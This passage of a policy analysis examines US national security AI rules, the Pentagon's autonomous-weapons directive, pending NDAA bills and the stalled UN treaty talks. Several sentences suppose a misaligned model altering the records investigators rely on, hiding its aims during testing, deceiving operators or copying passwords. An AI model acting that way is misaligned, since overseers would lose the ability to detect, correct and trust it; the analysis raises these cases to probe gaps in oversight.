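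Some of the support comes from people who want military AI to be safe. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's former AI centre, told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break" with the earlier policy and approved of the emphasis on testing, steerability and controllability. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had found California's SB 53 too weak as a national standard, also welcomed the order. Rocco's statement for the group, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, highlighted the updated policies and the plans to recruit technical staff.

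In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz separately assess the memo, NSPM-11, for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the government needs its own means of checking models because it depends on ones it did not build and cannot reproduce. He reads NSPM-11 as requiring both speed and safeguards. He credits it with bringing testing in-house, whereas the Biden administration had sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests.

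Under NSM-25, the civilian AI Safety Institute tested models for dangers to the public, such as help with biological weapons, but the White House had already expressly left each agency to evaluate the models it wanted to use for national security. NSPM-11 adds a plan for common evaluation methods, so that the CIA and the army need not each invent their own.

The argument for relying on the chain of command is that responsibility works best when it rests on one person. A commander who must explain a failed system has a strong reason to test it, and understands the mission better than a regulator would. A long approval process can weaken that sense of responsibility, because when six offices have signed a form, none feels responsible for the result. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, notes that experts from both parties have argued for human accountability for years, and finds more continuity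 than change between the memoranda.

Nguyen also identifies trust as the main difficulty. He writes that the White House has spent eighteen months showing that it believes executive power has no constraints, and that a human accountability framework works only if those who enforce it respect institutional checks. A chain of command is much better at preventing mistakes that superiors want to avoid than abuses that they order, because everyone in it answers to the person at the top. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as one that pursues a "lawful objective", which gives a subordinate some grounds to refuse. But Nguyen points out that the order does not settle whether companies, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide what is lawful.

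EPIC objects that NSPM-11 gives agencies little information on how to protect rights and offers no replacement for the framework's prohibitions and minimum practices. It also criticises the references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and privacy protections extend to many non-citizens in the United States. Staff who read only the memorandum might think it lets their agency ignore those people's rights, which a memorandum cannot lawfully do.

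Most checks in the 2024 framework were internal, run by boards and officers who reported to the head of the agency, so critics overstate the change if they mean that Trump removed outside oversight. A few gave outsiders information: the yearly count of waivers, the public lists of any further uses that departments chose to restrict, and a requirement that privacy officers include waivers in their reports to Congress under a 2007 statute. Losing these makes it harder for Congress and the press to know when to ask questions. Nguyen wants Congress to write the order's assurance and accountability provisions into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and Horowitz urges Congress to keep watching these uses in this year's defence bill.

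### The Homeland Security waiver

An agency can easily weaken a prohibition that rests only on policy. In September 2026, for example, the Department of Homeland Security revised Directive 139-08, its internal rules on AI, which also cover its intelligence offices and national security systems. According to MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of the directive, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS".

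The officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons for the waiver. The waiver must also comply with law, regulation and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the directive requires no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public and no expiry date. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he said. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, expects that a competent chief AI officer could explain away any conflict with other policies.

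The directive bars officers from arresting or searching anyone, or denying government benefits, solely because of an AI output. It also bars the department from using AI for improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". FedScoop reports that in the same month Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the department, awarded a $125 million contract for services to monitor a million people and identify potential crime and fraud before it happens. The agency replied that it would assess any AI in the contract for consistency with the directive. If the assessment found a conflict, the chief AI officer could waive the prohibition. Neither news report describes a case of the chief AI officer using this power.

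A department may have good reason to seek a waiver, such as testing a prohibited technique to learn how criminals use it or responding to an emergency that the drafters did not foresee. The 2024 framework also allowed waivers, but only of safeguards, for limited periods and with reports to the White House. Homeland Security's waiver provision has no time limit and covers the prohibitions as well as the safeguards.

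The condition on government-wide policy is also weaker than it would have been before June 2026. Until then, it would have prevented the department from using a waiver to avoid the framework's nine prohibitions in its national security systems. NSPM-11 has since rescinded the framework, and the policy meant to govern these systems is not publicly available. M-25-21 still limits waivers for the department's civilian AI, but existing law is almost the only publicly known limit on waivers for its intelligence work.

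### Laws on collection and laws on analysis

Existing law deals better with surveillance than with false conclusions, the two kinds of disaster in the intelligence scenario. Most American intelligence law controls how agencies collect information. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, for example, generally requires an order from a special court before the government may wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence. The act and the Fourth Amendment apply whether a person or a model listens to the recordings.

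AI lets agencies learn far more from information they already hold or can buy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain records of a suspect's past movements from a phone company. Federal agencies have nevertheless bought similar location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and the Court has not decided whether they may. An AI model could analyze such records for a whole city, which a few dozen analysts could never do, and combine them with each person's purchases, contacts and public posts. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance, so it does not stop agencies from buying and analyzing the data this way if government lawyers consider the purchases lawful.

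The laws governing intelligence collection offer almost no protection against a mistaken assessment. If a model treated a three-year-old report of troop movements as new and predicted an attack, the agency might still have obtained all of its information lawfully. In that case, the Constitution and the surveillance statutes would provide no remedy.

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. The Act requires the Director of National Intelligence to assign someone to ensure that finished analysis is objective, draws on all available sources and follows proper methods. Regular reviews must consider whether reports describe the reliability of their sources and express uncertainty properly. These standards also apply to reports that an AI model helped to write. Such a report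 would fail them if it presented old troop movements as new.

But the reviewers examine selected reports, usually after policymakers have read them, and the statute does not require anyone to test the software, because its drafters had human analysts in mind. A reviewer can ask an analyst why she trusted a source and judge her later work accordingly, but a language model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The same fault in a model may also affect thousands of reports at once.

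Congressional committees and inspectors general can examine more than how agencies collect intelligence. The National Security Act requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant failures. The committees see classified material and influence the agencies' budgets, so they could demand a model's test results before an agency relied on it. No general rule requires them to, and they depend heavily on what the agencies tell them. Inspectors general can investigate a badly tested system as well as an illegal one, but their independence has limits. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

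Pentagon guidance in force since 8 September 2026 addresses unreliable AI output in software development. Developers must treat code written by AI as unverified input and review it as rigorously as code written by people. A person must approve changes to functions critical to safety or security, and teams must record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An intelligence agency could adopt similar rules for analysis. Readers would then know which model had drafted a paragraph and, if it contained an error, could trace other reports that might repeat it. The 2024 framework's warning label was a small step in this direction, but NSPM-11's public text has no equivalent.

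None of the statutes on collection, analysis or oversight requires an agency to check whether a model is misaligned. NSPM-11's assurance pillar comes closest, but the executive branch writes the tests, runs them and decides who sees the results. Inspectors general and congressional committees could still investigate after an incident, but they would depend on the network's records, which a misaligned model could have changed if it had access to them.

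## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the bill to make it law

NSPM-11 leaves the detailed rules for autonomous weapons to an older Pentagon document, Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012, and Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the current text in January 2023. The directive requires designers to leave room for human judgment, prescribes tests, and makes senior officials approve the most autonomous designs twice. It does not ban any weapon, unlike the treaty that many governments want from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. NSPM-11 ordered a revision of the directive. The directive is defence policy, but the Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write much of it into law.

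### Which weapons the directive covers

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves, from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may still find, track and rank targets and time the shot. An operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not all tanks of a certain model.

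The distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on who picks the target, not on how advanced the software is. A simple missile that circles until it detects any enemy radar is autonomous, while a weapon whose AI proposes fifty targets to a soldier, who clicks on each one, is semi-autonomous.

*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. Small changes in wording can greatly affect which weapons a definition covers. One 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress covers any weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. With the word "or", this definition could include a homing missile that a soldier has aimed at a particular tank, because the missile completes the attack by itself.

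The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or anything that is not a weapon system, so it excludes much decision-support software. It covers software that ranks targets inside a missile battery's own controls, but probably not a program that produces the same ranking on a headquarters network.

According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war with Iran, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. Whether or not AI helped select the school, a model using the same data could recommend it as a target. The directive would not require anyone to test that model unless it was part of a weapon. The directive also binds only the Department of Defense, so the CIA could operate armed drones without following it.

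### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the area, the time, the type of target and the conditions under which the weapon must stop.

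Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without further human input. Even a weapon with a human supervisor may fire before the supervisor reacts.

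There is a good case for flexible wording, because any single fixed requirement would be too strict for some situations or too loose for others. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, and the ship could be sunk if a sailor had to approve every interception. An attack on a vehicle in a crowded town usually leaves more time and endangers more bystanders, so it calls for more human judgment.

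But the officials who want a weapon also decide how much human judgment is appropriate for it, and the directive sets no minimum that an objector could cite. In practice, reviewers must consider the question, but a determined department can answer it as it likes.

Other, more concrete requirements are that trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also require that people can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. These principles would matter if a weapon used a misaligned model, but a model that concealed its aims during testing might not show such behaviour until combat.

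### How a drone swarm would pass through the reviews

Suppose the army wants a swarm of 200 small armed drones. One operator launches the swarm over an area ten kilometres square, where the drones search for mobile missile launchers, share what they detect and divide the targets among themselves. Because the army expects the enemy to jam radio links, the drones attack without further approval.

The need for senior approval depends on the intended use, as these versions of the swarm show.

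| Version of the swarm | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Searches an area and attacks any launcher it recognises | Yes |
| Attacks only a particular group of launchers that an operator has selected, and has no autonomous mode | No |
| Intercepts missiles aimed at a crewed ship or a base, under an operator's supervision | No |
| Protects other drones on a mission from incoming missiles, under an operator's supervision | No |
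| Stalls boat engines with microwaves, without lethal or physical force | No |
| Carries no weapons and only looks for targets | The directive does not apply |

Armed versions that are exempt from the senior review still need testing and a legal review, and the department must document why they are exempt. The army cannot avoid the senior review by adding a semi-autonomous setting, because a weapon that also has an autonomous mode still needs approval.

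The search-and-attack version needs its first approval before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must all agree. They check that the design:

- allows appropriate human judgment;
- keeps attacks within the time and area that the commander intends, and otherwise stops or asks for new instructions;
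- accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- minimises the probability and consequences of failures.

They also need plans for realistic testing and for following the AI principles, and a preliminary legal review. They might ask what a drone in this swarm does when wind carries it over the boundary, or how it tells a launcher from a lorry carrying pipes.

The army then has to test the swarm in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that nobody designed. For example, each drone might recognise launchers well alone, but if one mistook a lorry for a launcher, the error could spread through the shared data until forty drones attacked the lorry. After initial operational testing, the army must test further changes to check that they have not weakened critical safety features.

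The directive sets no maximum error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". If tests show that 2% of attacks hit the wrong vehicle, the reviewers must decide whether that is acceptable. An air force short of missiles might accept more errors than one with plenty of alternatives.

The army needs a second approval before it can field the swarm. For this one, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers, who judged plans the first time, now verify that tests have shown how the swarm performs under realistic conditions, that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly, that operators have adequate training, that monitoring is in place and that lawyers have completed a full review. A working group made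 up entirely of federal employees and serving military personnel advises them, so no outside scientist takes part.

Later changes can restart the process. If the army wants the swarm to hunt supply trucks in a city, it needs two new approvals, because the targets and surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. It is less clear when a software update counts as substantial. If a supplier retrains the recognition model every month, each version might differ only slightly from the last, but the twelfth might differ greatly from the first.

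When there is an urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews. This waiver is narrower than the one at Homeland Security because the testing duties, the legal review and the rule on human judgment still apply. But the directive sets no time limit on the waiver and does not require the deputy secretary to tell Congress or the public about it. Officials could have good reason to ask for one if an enemy suddenly fielded weapons the military could not otherwise stop, and in a large war almost every weapon could be urgent.

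The reviews are better at preventing an individual weapon from malfunctioning than at preventing escalation. Neither checklist has an item on how an enemy's autonomous weapons might respond or how many copies the army intends to deploy. The swarm could stay inside its area, hit only launchers and pass every test, yet provoke an automated counterattack within seconds. Officials could consider that risk under the heading of realistic enemy action, but the directive does not require their approval for additional swarms of a design they have already approved.

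### The revision due in September

NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days to revise the directive, so the new version was due on 3 September 2026. The department does not appear to have published it by the end of November, and the 2023 text remains the latest public version. The NDAA for 2024 requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so the committees may learn of a revision before the public does.

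Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth in a letter what the department was considering, and told NOTUS the following week that he had not received an answer. He fears that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, is less worried about the revision. He says the current text was meant to adapt to new technology, and he trusts the military to put reliability first.

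Horowitz's confidence is more justified for some errors than for others. An army has good reason to reject a drone that attacks its own soldiers or misses the enemy. But it is less likely to notice that a drone sometimes attacks civilian lorries far behind the front, unless someone investigates each strike and counts the mistakes.

The department's own deadlines also put it under pressure. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that his memorandum calls for a path to establishing the command by October 2027 and a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The army has separately ordered its staff to speed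 up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance, with fielding by the 2028 fiscal year. A revised directive could shorten the two reviews to suit these plans, or keep both and give them enough staff to work faster.

### What ten officials told the auditors

The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's principles and strategy for responsible AI. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a study of whether project teams follow them. It surveyed ten officials working on ten weapons and tools, out of more than 300 AI projects at the Pentagon, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an article by the American broadcaster NPR, published by KJZZ. Some of the ten projects identify targets automatically, while others process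 surveillance data or support tactical decisions.

Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said the requirements for their projects did not align with the department's "Responsible AI tenets", six guidelines from a 2021 memo. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

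Testing is meant to find risks, so it is not necessarily bad news that six teams identified some. A team that reports none may have built a safer system or may not have looked. The four projects with requirements inconsistent with the tenets are more worrying. Engineers build and test to a project's requirements, so a safeguard missing from the requirements may also be missing from the finished system.

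A sample of ten is too small to show how common these problems are. Even if GAO had chosen the projects at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 12% and 74%, at 95% confidence. The sample is still good evidence that some Pentagon AI projects do not follow the tenets, because officials had little reason to invent failings in their own work.

The tenets are also weaker than the directive. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not "a department instruction". A weapon that needs senior approval must have a monitoring regime before the army fields it, regardless of what the weapon's team told GAO. For a surveillance tool that is not part of a weapon, the tenets only encourage monitoring.

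The staffing figures cover the whole office, so they do not have the problem of a small sample. The department authorised its Responsible AI Division, which helps teach project teams about the guidelines, to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, too few to give much help to more than 300 projects, and GAO judged that it was unlikely to fill the rest.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the understaffing and more clearly define the responsibilities and meeting schedule of the office that oversees AI rules. The Pentagon agreed to both but had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after the report appeared.

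### The Senate committee's text

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI, and to create a standard framework for assessing the models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the NDAA for 2027.

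The committee's text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and takes substantial parts from another by Senator Mark Kelly, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the text into the main bill. The text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that weapons must enable people to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

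The text spells out what this involves. Autonomous weapons and military AI systems would need to:

- let operators supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give operators adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

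The bill would also write the directive's review process into law. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official who oversees realistic weapons tests independently of the development teams, would have to make sure that weapons work as intended against adaptive enemies. A new repository would hold records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The records and the repository are probably the most useful additions. If an army drone attacked a lorry, investigators could see what the drone had detected and why it had classified the lorry as a launcher. If the navy had reported a similar near miss a month earlier, the army might have corrected the fault in time. The directive requires monitoring but does not create a shared record of incidents across the services.

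The Senate draft also covers uses of AI beyond weapons that select their own targets. It would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch and would restrict surveillance inside the United States. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, welcomes the draft's provisions on verifying AI models and assessing their effect on privacy.

Accounts of the surveillance rule differ. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the country. NOTUS describes a ban on tracking "constitutionally protected groups or individuals". The Arms Control Association finds the protection less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals.

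### Kelly's bill and the room it leaves

Kelly's proposal, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, requires weapons to have mechanisms for supervision and intervention, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". These qualifiers could let a designer avoid the requirement by building a weapon that cannot meet it. For example, the army designed its swarm to work without a radio link, so it could argue that intervention during the mission is not appropriate for that design.

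Kelly's bill is stronger on testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to certify an autonomous weapon that can act without human supervision before the military could field it. An independent team would first try to jam, deceive and manipulate it, and testers would have to repeat tests after any significant software update or change in the operating environment. The director would also publish testing standards within 18 months, unclassified as far as practicable.

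The incident repository in Kelly's bill would include cases in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent, even if it never fired. Aviation safety systems, which the bill names as a model, also collect near misses, because these happen more often than crashes and reveal the same faults. Operators could report problems without fear of reprisal. They would also be assessed regularly on whether they could still identify targets and fight without the autonomous system.

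### Rival bills

Other members of Congress wanted to cover more kinds of AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill (2026) defines "high-consequence" uses, including intelligence support for lethal targeting, cyber operations, decision support in time-sensitive operations, and surveillance inside the United States. It would cover the headquarters program that the directive does not. But the Secretary of Defense would have to designate the uses, so the bill's reach would depend largely on the secretary's willingness to do so.

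Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) sets design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise or recommend targets. It also requires named individuals to be accountable for each system. This addresses a weakness in the chain of command, where the designer, tester, commander and operator may each assume that another is responsible for an error. However, the person named may still be unable to understand or stop the system.

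In July, a Republican and two Democrats in the House introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. Missile defence would be exempt.

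The word "or" weakens the rule on human control, because an army could choose general oversight instead of approving each target. The second check is stricter and would probably prevent the army from using its swarm as planned, since the drones find their targets only after launch. It could still fail if the other source was wrong. The school in Iran, for example, was listed as a military facility in the forces' own data, so an officer who checked an AI recommendation against those data would have confirmed the mistake.

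### Objections to the committee's text

The committee's bill attracts criticism for encouraging the weapons it regulates. It draws on the Coons-Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would make it department policy "to maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", with continuous and rigorous human oversight. The committee kept the instruction to maximise uses. A department that must both maximise uses and maintain oversight may find it easier to show progress on adoption, which it can measure by counting drones, than on the quality of human judgment.

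NOTUS notes that the text also does not explain what human judgment would look like. Its list of mechanisms helps, but does not settle whether a commander who launches 200 drones and then leaves has exercised enough judgment. Supporters can reply that a statute should set the principle and leave commanders to apply it, as the law of armed conflict does with proportionality.

A practical objection is that the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could have too few people to carry out any new duties Congress gives it. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Section 917 of the same bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing. The command's main task would be to supply these weapons, so its testers would be less independent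 than the director's.

Critics on the other side worry that a law could not keep up with the technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that new inventions can make an AI policy outdated within six months, and that the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries bring to the battlefield. This argument is strongest against detailed technical rules, such as a fixed test for one type of image-recognition model, but weak against requirements to keep records or report accidents, which will be useful whatever the technology. Congress also passes an NDAA every year, so it can correct an obsolete rule sooner than it could in most other fields.

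### The bill after the November elections

The Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9 and reported it on 15 June, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). On 14 July a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, and the Senate had not taken the bill up again by mid-November. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on 22 July.

Democrats then won majorities in both chambers on 3 November, although Republicans keep control until the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise between the two bills. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that they were still working on it when Congress returned from its Thanksgiving break at the end of November. The committees have not published a compromise text, so it is unclear whether the rules on autonomous weapons have survived.

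The main obstacles to passage have little to do with AI. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identifies overall defence spending as the hardest issue, followed by how Congress should respond to renewed military action against Iran. A useful rule on autonomous weapons could therefore fail because the parties disagree about a defence budget of more than a trillion dollars.

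If Congress does not enact the NDAA by 3 January, both bills expire. Supporters of the autonomous-weapons rules would then have to start again, but probably from a stronger position. Reed, who helped write the text the committee relied on, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. Adam Smith, in line to chair the House committee, has promised more oversight of the department. A new bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

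### What would change if the directive became law

Above all, the bill would change who can relax the rules. The president can now order a revision and the department can carry it out, as NSPM-11 shows. If Congress enacted the testing duties, the department's Barrier Removal Board could not waive them to speed up the swarm, and a later president could not repeal them by memorandum.

If the statute copied the directive's waiver for urgent need, the deputy secretary could still allow the military to skip both reviews. Congress could limit each waiver to a year and require a classified notice to the defence committees within days. Either condition would leave the military free to act in an emergency but make it harder to use waivers routinely.

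The bill would improve oversight more than it would improve access to the courts. GAO and the inspector general could audit the department against a legal duty instead of the department's own directive, and congressional committees could withhold money from a program that ignored that duty. A family whose relatives died in a mistaken strike would probably gain nothing, because American courts rarely hear claims about military operations abroad and the bill's main remedies are reports and reviews. Presidents often claim that parts of an NDAA interfere with their powers as commander in chief, and the current president could make the same objection to limits on how forces use a weapon.

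Legislation would not by itself make the rules stricter. A statute that repeated the directive word for word would still not ban any weapon, define "appropriate" or stop 200 drones from choosing their own targets once three senior officials had agreed. It would also not apply to the CIA or require anyone to assess the risk of escalation between two countries' swarms. Horowitz nevertheless told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by enshrining "the centrality of the human" in decisions about force.

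## International humanitarian law and the treaty talks on autonomous weapons

EU legislators justified the AI Act's military exemption partly by calling public international law the more appropriate framework. For weapons, that mainly means international humanitarian law, much of which is in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I of 1977. These treaties regulate attacks in detail, whatever technology a force uses, but contain almost nothing on how to build, test or monitor software, which is most of what the AI Act covers. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed adding rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but in November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

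### What the law requires of an attack

The previous section described a swarm of 200 drones that hunts for missile launchers without further approval. An army that launched it would have three main duties.

The first is distinction, which allows forces to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. They may not use a weapon that they cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The law sets no maximum error rate. A lawyer might accept the swarm hitting the wrong vehicle in 2% of its attacks in an empty desert. In a town full of lorries, the rate could be 30%, and using the same swarm there would probably be indiscriminate.

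Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Attacking a launcher that is about to fire on a city justifies more risk to bystanders than attacking a broken one being taken for repair, but a drone may recognise both only as launchers. The commander therefore has to judge proportionality before launching the drone, and keep the area small enough and the mission short enough for that judgment to remain valid.

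The duty of precaution requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. When a bus full of refugees stopped beside a launcher, nobody could recall the drone swarm because the radio links were jammed. The army could argue that recalling the drones was not feasible, but a critic could reply that it should therefore have chosen another weapon.

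These duties bind states and armed groups, and individuals can go to prison for serious breaches. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined Additional Protocol I, but customary law still requires them to respect distinction and proportionality. Prosecution is unlikely when the software is at fault. War crimes generally require intent, or in some courts recklessness, so an officer who reasonably trusted a well-tested weapon would have committed no crime. The state would still be responsible for an unlawful attack, though victims seldom have a court where they can claim compensation.

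### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review, usually through defence ministry lawyers, and need not publish the findings, show them to another government or disclose that a review took place. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only a small minority are known to have a formal review procedure. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also requires these reviews.

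A serious review would force an army to do some testing, because a lawyer needs performance data to judge whether a drone can tell launchers from lorries. This is the best evidence for the EU legislators' claim. But the lawyer needs to know only whether forces can use the weapon lawfully in the expected conditions. A model with a tendency to deceive its operators could pass if the tendency did not appear in the tests.

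Reviews are also hard to apply to software, because neither Article 36 nor the Pentagon's directive makes clear when an update requires a new review. In September 2026, France and the United States said the review of modified systems still needed work, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States also disagree about whether decision-support systems that only rank targets count as a means or method of warfare.

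### Where humanitarian law stops

Humanitarian law does not require safety tests for loss of control. A misaligned model that copied passwords on a headquarters network would not break the rules on attacks, because it would not have attacked anyone. States must investigate suspected war crimes, but they do not have to report malfunctions or near misses. If a drone locks on to a school bus but runs out of battery before it strikes, there are no victims to prompt an investigation.

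Most international humanitarian law also applies only during armed conflict. If a president sent armed drones against protesters, human rights law would apply, but humanitarian law would not until the fighting became intense and the other side was organised. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, warns in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that police could acquire autonomous weapons built to attack people. Using them would probably violate the human rights rule that police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

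The EU legislators' claim therefore holds for the decision to attack, but not for the testing of models or for surveillance in peacetime.

### The talks that ran to 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols restrict particular weapons, including landmines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

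In 2023 the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" by the end of 2026, as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The mandate left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, who repeatedly revised a draft known as the rolling text.

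The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December version, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair later explained that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Like the Pentagon's directive, the description excludes weapons that attack only a particular formation their operators have chosen.

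The draft that reached the final session prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit. It required human judgment and control, testing in realistic and variable conditions, and adequate predictability and reliability. The ICRC wanted two additions:

- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it struggled to imagine realistic combat in which they would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering;
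- a limit to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it.

The experts adopted neither. Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening the text during the last week, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The version the group adopted by consensus on the night of 4 September no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Those provisions were the closest the talks came to a safety test for loss of control. According to the chair, the text still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

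### The November review conference

The parties had to decide at a five-day conference in November what to do with the elements. Most supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article that favours a treaty, describes how the wording was weakened overnight. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", then simply an instrument. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. on 21 November, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

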